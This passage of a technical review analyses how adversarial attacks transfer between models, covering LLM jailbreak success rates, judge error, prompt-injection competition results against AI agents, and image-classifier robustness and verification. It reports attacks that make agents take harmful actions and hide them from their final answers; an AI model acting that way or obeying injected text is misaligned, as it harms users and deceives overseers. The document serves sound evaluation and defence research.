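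|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts by assuming independent attempts, probably because successes are concentrated in certain test cases and further attempts on the others mostly fail. The formula therefore can't replace testing with the full number of attempts. The relative gap between models also shrinks with more attempts. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly 15 times that against Claude Opus 5 after one attempt and 10 times after fifteen.

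Schneier also compares Sol's rate of 3.1% after one attempt with Opus 5's 2.0% after fifteen. Comparing rates after different numbers of attempts is usually a mistake, but this ranking holds because Opus 5 has the lower rate despite facing more attempts.

In a pairwise test, both models should get the same number of tries. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, drew up to 35 responses per prompt from small models but only one from large models. This suits their purpose of screening prompts with small models before a large one answers. But it would distort a transfer rate if a single unsafe response among the 35 counted as a success. A prompt with a 5% chance of producing an unsafe response on each try would appear to transfer 83% of the time.

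### Judge error

The second condition of Chouldechova and colleagues, valid measurement, depends largely on the judge. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. The expected score for one response per request is:

expected score = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

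In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each, but one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. The error rates below are calculated from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
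| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. To correct the scores, an evaluator can rearrange the formula:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.50. The correction requires people to check a sample of verdicts for each model, and also for each attack, because some attacks produce garbled answers that a judge may mistake for compliance.

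Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and co-authors for one jailbreak. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

False positives matter more when an attack gets many tries. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% in 50 tries and 98% in 392. These figures assume independent errors, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request will probably misclassify similar answers, which would make the real figures lower. Having a person check the flagged response is still worthwhile.

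Random judge errors create false disagreement and shrink real differences. If two models comply with every request and the judge recognises 90% of the successes, its verdicts on the two models will differ on 18% of prompts. Subtracting self-disagreement removes this false disagreement if the judge has the same error rates on both models; otherwise, some remains. With equal error rates, the corrected score becomes (TPR − FPR)² · (p − q)², which is smaller than the real difference. For the judge from the example, whose TPR and FPR are 0.60 apart on each model, only 36% of the original value would remain.

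Percent agreement can overstate how well two judges agree. Larsen had two judge models label the same responses from two of the four models, and the judges agreed 89.1% of the time. Most of the responses were refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62. Switching from one judge to the other lowered the share of requests with mixed verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27.3%.

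### Attack strength and similarity between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied which jailbreaks transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. A judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

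A jailbreak prompt's strength on a model is the average score of the model's ten responses, and its success is the highest score. The two can differ widely, since nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten responses.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They counted a prompt as successful if the target's highest score was at least 0.5, then calculated the AUROC (another name for AUC), which here is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

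An attacker can use the AUROC to judge whether the source is useful for choosing prompts, but not to estimate how many of the chosen prompts will work. The AUROC can be the same for a target on which 5% of the prompts work as for one on which 80% work, so it is not a transfer rate.

Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others with the closest internal representations. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' sets, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For every highly similar pair, an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target well. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so low similarity doesn't rule out transfer.

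Angell and colleagues show the relationship between model similarity and attack transfer in scatter plots without giving a correlation coefficient, so the size of the effect is hard to state. Their twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, but averaging the two directions leaves 190 distinct values, and these are not independent because many pairs share a model or a family. The relationship looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Similarity was also measured at the layer that best predicted transfer, so the fit would probably be somewhat worse on new models.

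An experiment by Angell and colleagues provides better evidence that similarity matters. In three pairs, they trained the source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Among prompts that were strong on the source, average success on the target also rose in all three pairs, at every strength threshold they tried from 0.5 to 0.9.

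However, training also changes which prompts are strong on the source. The averages before and after training therefore cover different sets of prompts, a weakness shared by the conditional transfer rate. Also tracking one fixed set of prompts would separate the two effects. The experiment covers only three pairs of models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

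### Transfer matrices from red-teaming competitions

Outsiders can't inspect the internal representations of most commercial models, but they can test whether attacks transfer between them. The largest transfer matrices come from public red-teaming competitions, in which participants win prizes for making models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with 22 models, nearly 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers tested attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

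A later competition produced a more detailed matrix. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including 8,648 successes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing that action. The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on the same 13 models and two others. The table shows conditional transfer rates for several sources.

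| Source of the attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages may no longer hold. The matrix still illustrates how to read such results.

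Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. They may be right, but the rows aren't directly comparable. The Claude Opus 4.5 row is based on only 44 attacks, so a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the two main rounds, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks on Opus 4.5 may therefore come from easier scenarios, where other models would also fail more often. Comparing source models only on scenarios where participants broke both would remove much of this problem. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate transfer rates.

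#### Reruns on the source model

Dziemian and colleagues also reran each attack on the model it came from, and many failed the second time. The diagonal of their matrix can therefore be below 100%, unlike the diagonal of a matrix of conditional rates for classifiers. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least 50% of the time, about as often as attacks on several much less robust models.

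An attack that works on the source model 30% of the time can enter the collection after one success and then fail on about 70% of reruns on that same model. A transfer rate of 40% therefore means something different if the attacks succeed on 50% of source reruns than if they succeed on 100%. In the first case, they work almost as well on the target as on the source.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model and warn that results from a single run may be unreliable. They recommend several runs per attack and a bootstrap. The evaluator should also estimate the rerun rate from fresh responses, because counting the success that got an attack into the collection would bias the estimate upwards.

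#### Averages for each target

Across the whole collection of 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. These averages include attacks found on the target itself. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% is about 67 successes. If at least half of the 44 attacks found on it worked again, they made up about a third or more of those successes, despite being less than 2% of the collection.

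The averages also depend on the mix of sources, most of which are less robust models. During the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate per attempt, at 8.5%. In the reruns, Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were more vulnerable. The two rankings need not agree, because the competition measured how easily people could find attacks on a model, while the reruns measured how well the model resisted a fixed collection.

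#### Why the matrices are asymmetric

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for web agents. Its transfer rate is the share of tasks hijacked on the source model that an attacker can also hijack on the target model. The rate averaged 82.5% with GPT-5 as the source and 39.1% with DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model.

When every model faces the same attacks, the conditional transfer rate can differ by direction just because one model is more robust. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 100 succeed on robust model A, 400 succeed on weaker model B, and 90 succeed on both. Transfer is 90% from A to B (90/100) but 22.5% from B to A (90/400), because the same 90 attacks are divided by a different number of successes.

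An attacker can still use the asymmetry, since an attack that works on A will probably work on B. To see whether the models share weaknesses, the evaluator should divide each transfer rate by the target's overall success rate. Attacks that work on A succeed on B 90% of the time, compared with 40% for all attacks, a ratio of 2.25. In the other direction, the rates are 22.5% and 10%, which give the same ratio.

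## What pairwise scores show about robustness

A classifier is robust on a seed image if it correctly labels every image within the perturbation budget of that seed, and its robust accuracy is the share of seeds where it is robust. A pairwise test checks only one altered image per seed, or a few thousand if the attack searches by querying the classifier. Its scores are therefore indirect evidence of robustness, and they don't support several conclusions that people commonly draw from them.

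### What one altered image proves

If two models give different labels to an altered image, or both mislabel it, later tests don't change that result. A classifier's scores normally change smoothly with the input, so the same result also holds in some region around the image, although the region may be tiny.

Matos Júnior and colleagues call the safety risk of ordinary adversarial examples arguable, but write that difference-inducing ones "represent an actual risk" because two models concretely disagree. In their example, two networks steer slightly right when given a photograph of a road. After the attack, one goes almost straight and the other still steers right. They comment, "Regardless of which network is incorrect, there exists a problem."

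That is reasonable for a car that relies on both networks, but the paper presents DAEGEN as a test of one network, with the second as a surrogate. If only the surrogate is wrong, the test has found no fault in the network that drives the car. Two different steering angles can also both be acceptable. The angles in the example differ by 0.21, apparently in degrees, which would barely change the car's path. If the unit is radians, the gap is about 12 degrees, which would change the path a great deal.

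Disagreement between two models doesn't make an adversarial example more dangerous. If an altered image makes both networks steer off the road in the same way, DAEGEN doesn't count it because the networks agree. Yet this is the worst case for a car that uses the second network as a check. The danger also depends on whether anyone can change individual pixels in the camera's image, as DAEGEN does. A difference-inducing image is an easy way to find a probable fault without labels, but we need evidence about how people use the models to call it an actual risk.

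Matos Júnior and colleagues also make the narrower claim that an image two models label differently shows a difference between their decision boundaries, the points at which a model's label changes. This is true by definition. They also call such an image a failure of transferability, but that holds only if one of the models still labels it correctly. When Liu and colleagues tested GoogLeNet on adversarial images made using VGG-16, it rarely did.

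A high disagreement rate doesn't show which model is more robust. If only A fails on 40 of 100 seeds and only B fails on 5, the rate is 45%, and it would also be 45% with the two counts reversed. Reporting the two counts separately doesn't show which model is more robust either, because they depend on which model the attack tried to fool. For example, the search by Wang, Zhang and colleagues could usually make either version of Mistral-7B comply while the other refused. Comparing robustness requires running the same strong attack directly on each model.

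### Low transfer and the upper bound

Any attack within the budget tries an image that a robust model must label correctly. If the model mislabels it, the model isn't robust on that seed. If the model labels it correctly, another image within the budget might still fool it. Therefore:

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack with the same budget

Transferred attacks also give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A transfer success rate of 5% on clean-correct seeds means that robust accuracy on those seeds is at most 95%, but it could be as low as 0. An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a seed as lost if any of them fools the model.

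The bound from transfer can be very loose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with two sets of images, one made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other on the robust model itself, using a budget of 4/255. The table shows how often each set fooled the robust model.

| Attack | Made on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Made on the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% | 32.2% |
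| FAP | 0.6% | 30.0% |
| MEF | 1.2% | 18.6% |
| AWT | 2.0% | 15.8% |
| OPS | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| BFA | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 0.6% | 2.0% |

An evaluator who ran only the transferred PGD attack would measure 99.6% accuracy. Direct PGD lowers that to 67.8%, a difference of 159 images out of 500. The 67.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

Low transfer doesn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. At the same budget, only seven PGD images from the ordinary ResNet-50 (1.4%) fooled a ViT-B that had not been trained to resist attacks, compared with two that fooled the robust ResNet-50. Because the choice of source model can change transfer greatly, a low rate may only mean that the evaluator picked a poor source for that target.

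### Gradient masking

A direct attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. PGD follows the model's gradient, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This problem is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 levels can still push many values to the next multiple and fool the classifier.

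A transferred attack avoids this obstacle because its gradient comes from another model, so it may fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does. Such a result is a sign of a faulty evaluation, because a white-box attacker can always copy the transferred image. At equal budgets, the best possible white-box attack therefore succeeds on every seed where a transferred attack does, so a lower measured success rate means the white-box search missed some adversarial images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this warning sign widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and Carlini and colleagues included it in their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

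A transferred attack can succeed more often than a direct one even when the defence doesn't mask gradients. PGD images from a robust ViT-B fooled the robust ResNet-50 7.4% of the time, while P2FA run directly on the ResNet-50 succeeded only 2.0% of the time. Direct PGD reached 32.2%, so the model's gradients are usable and P2FA is a weak direct attack on it. An evaluation can also be faulty when the transferred attack does no better than the direct one, because both attacks may be weak.

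Evaluators now use adaptive attacks, which they design around the defence under test. Defences such as purifiers make these attacks necessary. A purifier cleans an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, for example by blurring it, compressing it as a JPEG, or adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. Some purifiers have no usable gradient, some behave randomly, and some need too much memory for the attacker to compute the gradient through every step.

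Attackers can work around each problem. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random runs. An attacker can also compute the gradient through a lighter purifier and transfer the result. PGDTransfer, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, combines EOT with DDIM, a diffusion purifier set to only three denoising steps. The next table shows the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 behind three purifiers, again with a budget of 4/255.

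| Attack | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| PGD, ignoring the purifier | 31.4% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | 77.6% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| DiffAttack | 92.4% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| PGDTransfer | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |

With DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, the classifier has 94.0% accuracy under plain PGD and 36.4% under PGDTransfer. BPDA works well against the filter but poorly against DiffPure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so BPDA gets a bad gradient by treating them as if they changed nothing. PGDTransfer made its images on DDIM, not on DiffPure, so 36.4% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

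### High transfer between purifiers

PGDTransfer's success on many purifiers at once may mean the purifiers share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average transfer success rate of 80.4%, which includes the classifier without a purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%, ranging from 58.0% for ContrastDiff to 96.2% for a Gaussian filter. They conclude that breaking one purifier can expose the whole family to attack, including private systems the attacker has never queried.

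The perturbation's pattern must matter for high transfer here, because general damage from a perturbation of this size isn't enough to explain it. Plain PGD had the same budget, but its images fooled the eight purified systems only 16.5% of the time on average, and about 7 points of that is error without any attack. (The paper describes its 500 images as ones that every system labels correctly, but these clean errors contradict that.)

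The shared classifier is a more serious problem for their conclusion. All eight systems pass the purified image to the same ResNet-50, and PGDTransfer uses that network's gradient, so the attacker has full access to half of every target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. When they made the images on the mean filter instead of DDIM, success against DiffPure was only 7.4%, even with the same classifier.

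Their reply shows that sharing a classifier is not sufficient for high transfer, but it may still be necessary. At this budget, PGD images from the ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fool other ordinary classifiers. A private system with a different purifier and a different classifier could therefore be much harder to fool than one would expect from the 80.4% figure. Repeating the test with a different classifier behind each purifier would show whether high transfer requires a shared classifier.

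#### Sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues offer further evidence of a shared weakness by comparing adversarial sensitivity maps, which mark the parts of an image where a perturbation could affect the system. A classifier's map gives each colour value in the image the sign of its gradient, +1 or −1, or 0 if the gradient is very small. They measured the cosine similarity between two classifiers' maps and averaged it over 100 images. The average was close to zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier and consistently positive between robust classifiers.

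The test for purifiers adds random noise of 16/255 to an image and records how the purified output responds. A location gets 0 if the purifier removes the noise, −1 if the output always shifts in the same direction whatever the noise, and +1 if the output still depends on the noise. The +1 locations are the main ones an attacker can use. Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity.

The purifier result is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because the cosine also rises when two purifiers suppress noise in the same places. It can also be high by chance. If two purifiers each marked a random 60% of locations −1 and the rest 0, the cosine similarity of their maps would be about 0.6. A better test would count only the locations marked +1 in both maps and compare that count with the number expected by chance. The classifier maps have less of this problem because their positive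 and negative signs should roughly balance.

#### Robust classifiers and image encoders

Robust classifiers provide evidence that doesn't rely on shared components. PGD images from one robust classifier fooled others 5.8% of the time on average, even though PGD fooled the four robust source classifiers on only about 30% of images. PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image, and those images fooled other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. Successful attacks on robust models therefore seem to transfer more often than those on ordinary models.

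Wang, Zheng and colleagues also point out that PGD transferred between robust classifiers about as well as OPS, a specialised attack that averaged 5.9%. They attribute the transfer to the models rather than to attack design. But OPS fooled even its own robust source models on only 4.4% to 17.4% of images, so the similar results may mostly reflect how poorly OPS works on robust models.

A similar pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures. Adversarial images made on the ordinary encoder CLIP almost never fooled systems with the robust encoders FARE, TeCoA or SimCLIP. Between FARE and SimCLIP, transfer success was 11.6% in one direction and 11.8% in the other, close to the 12.8% and 13.8% that direct attacks achieved. These two encoders appear to share nearly all the weaknesses that this attack can find. But all the systems used the same language model, so the result has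 the same limitation as the purifier test.

### Gradient alignment and similarity scores

The usual explanation for transfer is that the models have similar gradients. For a small L2 step of length ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The step works as well as a direct attack when the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1) and has almost no effect when they are at right angles. The formula also includes the size of the target's gradient, so high transfer can come from a fragile target as well as from similar models.

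The two measures in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) help separate these effects. The first, α₁, is the ratio described earlier, the loss from a transferred perturbation divided by the loss from a direct one. For a model with one output and a small L2 budget, the size of the target's gradient cancels, so α₁ equals |cos θ|.

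The second measure, α₂, captures whether the two models' outputs move in a consistent way. Take two random images, each with a perturbation made on model 1. Let φ₁ be the angle between model 1's output changes on the two images, and φ₂ the angle between model 2's. Then:

α₂² = average of cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ over pairs of images

Suppose the attack always changes model 1's prediction from "cat" to "dog" and from "car" to "truck". If it always changes model 2's prediction from "cat" to "fox" and from "car" to "bus", α₂ is high although the wrong labels differ. If model 2's changes follow no pattern, α₂ is close to zero. α₂ also depends on how varied the changes are, which makes its values hard to compare across tasks. For example, two identical models would score only about 0.71 if their changes were split equally between two perpendicular directions.

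Liang and colleagues prove that extended versions of α₁ and α₂, together with some properties of the models, determine how closely one model's gradients can match the other's after the best linear adjustment of the outputs. The extended versions cover every direction of change in the input, but a single attack tests only the direction with the largest effect, so its transfer is partial evidence that the models' gradients are similar.

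The experiments tested whether transfer of attacks predicts how well a network trained on one task adapts to another; they did not measure robustness. For five image networks, the correlation between α₁ and the loss after adaptation was modest (−0.51) and in the expected direction. A simple fully connected network and AlexNet had nearly equal α₁ values, 0.346 and 0.337, yet reached 28% and 55% accuracy on the new task. For four text models, the correlation between α₁ and adaptation was 0.27. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from so few models.

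#### Transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, reverse the argument and use transfer to measure how similar two models are. Their score, called SAT, is the logarithmic measure mentioned earlier:

SAT(A, B) = log(max(ε, 100 · (T(A→B) + T(B→A)) / 2))

T is the transfer success rate on inputs that both models label correctly, and ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The maximum is log 100, or about 4.6.

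Researchers computed SAT for every pair of 69 ImageNet classifiers, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 images. The basic type of network, such as convolutional network or transformer, explained more of the variation in SAT than any other design choice, but the design of the input layer also mattered. When they grouped the models into ten clusters by SAT, several versions of ResNet fell into one cluster, and transformers that cut the image into 16-by-16 patches fell into another.

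A high SAT score isn't evidence that similarity causes transfer, because SAT defines similarity by transfer. The clusters are better evidence, since they could be compared with model designs known independently of SAT. But the researchers selected models with accuracy between 79% and 83% and left out unusual training methods. Among models with more varied training, design may matter less. The ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, yet PGD images rarely transferred between them in either direction.

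The score is also based on the assumption that an attack nearly always fools the model it was made on. Hwang and colleagues warn that adversarial training can break this assumption. Direct PGD fools the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images, so comparing this model with itself would give a SAT of about 3.5 instead of 4.6. A low SAT between robust models may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a difference between the models.

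### Whether similarity predicts transfer

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found little sign that attacks transfer more between similar networks, as would be expected if shared weaknesses cause transfer. They ran 14 versions of common attacks on 20 convolutional networks and measured similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' internal activations on the same inputs. Similarity correlated with transfer for some networks but not for others, and no attack had a consistent correlation across all the networks.

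For black-box attacks, a decision tree trained to predict transfer rates came within one percentage point of the true rate 74% of the time if the attack was untargeted and 96% if it was targeted. The Carlini and Wagner attacks gave similar results. For white-box attacks as a whole, the tree did worse than predicting the average rate.

The successful predictions may depend little on similarity. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which largely identifies the network. Since the researchers split the pairs at random, most networks in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs. The tree could therefore learn each network's typical rate. Testing on networks excluded from training would show whether similarity helps predict results for a new model.

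The negative result is also uncertain. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity varies little. Some of the success rates also look wrong. The Carlini and Wagner attacks supposedly succeeded on 92% to 93% of images after transfer, but direct attacks averaged only 87%. Targeted PGD transferred at 75% and untargeted PGD at 46%, the reverse of what other studies find.

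These figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target still labelled correctly, though this is only an inference. Reading them that way wouldn't strengthen the correlation, because replacing every rate with 100% minus that rate reverses a correlation's sign without changing its size, and Klause and Bunzel report absolute values.

In *Bad Citrus*, Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022) found a stronger relationship. They ran PGD on 13 classifiers of small images and measured the distance between models by how their outputs responded when parts of an image changed. For each target, they correlated this distance with the success rate of attacks transferred from each of the other 12 models. The correlation averaged −0.594, so attacks generally transferred better between closer models. It was −0.871 for DenseNet-161 but almost zero for VGG-11, which was rarely fooled by attacks from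 any other model.

The choice of similarity measure may explain much of the contrast. Severi and colleagues compared how the models' outputs respond to changes in the input, which is close to what a gradient measures. CKA compares internal activations, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can behave alike even if their activations differ. In language models, however, the similarity of internal representations did help predict transfer.

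Severi and colleagues used only 100 images and a large perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels out of 255. Changes that large may account for part of the transfer by damaging the images for any model, although that wouldn't readily explain why attacks transfer better between more similar models. The evidence supports gradient similarity as one cause of transfer. But a high transfer rate alone doesn't prove that two models share a weakness, because a large budget or a fragile target can also produce a high rate.

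### When a search finds no difference

A differential attack that finds nothing is limited evidence that a compressed model behaves like the original. If the attack fails on all 100 seeds tested, the result is still consistent with it succeeding on up to about 3% of all seeds, and this limit applies only to the same attack with the same settings.

Another search might do much better, as DFLARE did compared with DiffChaser, and no attack can check every image. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value can usually take nine levels, so the number of possible images around one 224-by-224 colour seed has more than 143,000 digits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test covers one input, whereas formal verification can prove a property for every input in a region.

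#### What an equivalence proof covers

Two kinds of equivalence are relevant for pairs of networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define them for a chosen region of inputs:

- ε-equivalence: the two networks' numerical outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region.
- Top-1 equivalence: the two networks choose the same class on every input in the region.

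If Top-1 equivalence holds for every input within the attack budget around a seed, no attack on that seed within the budget can make the models disagree. ε-equivalence, which means that no class score differs by ε or more between the networks, also rules out disagreement if the first network's top score always leads the others by at least 2ε. In the second network, that score can be lower by less than ε and any other score can be higher by less than ε, so both networks choose the same class.

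Top-1 equivalence and ε-equivalence are both hard to check for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for these networks, and earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence. No known method is fast for all such networks, and in the worst case, checking becomes impractical as they grow.

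*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes an exact method for comparing two networks. The method divides the input region into pieces until both networks are linear on each piece, then compares their coefficients. It either proves the networks equivalent or finds an input on which they differ. It can also map the part of the region where they differ by more than a chosen amount. However, the number of pieces can grow enormously with the size of the networks.

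Faster methods calculate bounds instead. A simple approach joins the two networks into one and runs an ordinary verifier on it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this to check that a model and a smaller circuit extracted from it give nearly the same score to the correct class throughout an L∞ region. But bounding each network separately can give bounds that are too loose. If all we know is that each output lies between 0 and 1, we can only conclude that their difference lies between −1 and 1, even if the networks are identical.

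Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. Both receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example in which this method proves that the difference between two copies of a small network stays exactly zero, whereas bounding each copy separately leaves a gap. Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool based on this idea, and tested it on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN. Its median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general verifier.

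The advantage doesn't extend to Top-1 equivalence, the property closest to a disagreement rate of zero. If two classes have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference between the networks can change the label, so tight bounds on the difference don't prove agreement. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property based on the networks' confidence in their labels, which is easier to verify over large parts of the input space. For that property, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than the general verifier.

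#### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Published tests still use small networks. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly track differences to compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. They tested their method on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The collision-avoidance networks, a standard benchmark called ACAS Xu, have 300 hidden units each. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and there seems to be no published proof that two networks of that size agree on every input within a normal perturbation budget.

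Fukuda and colleagues' method is also incomplete. Its bounds can include outputs that the network never produces, so it may fail to prove a property that holds. Splitting the problem into smaller cases removes some of these false alarms, but not necessarily all. An evaluator should therefore report how many seeds have a proof, how many have a real counterexample and how many remain undecided.

A proof about a network may also not hold for the deployed version because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that most verification theory assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their calculations. This matters especially for quantized models, because rounding is what distinguishes them from the original. Teuber and colleagues mention a separate tool for quantized models, QEBVerif.

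Even a complete proof of equivalence doesn't show that either model is robust, because both could make the same mistake on every adversarial image. But if a verifier proves that the original labels every image in a region correctly, and the two models are also proven Top-1 equivalent on that region, then the compressed copy is robust there too.
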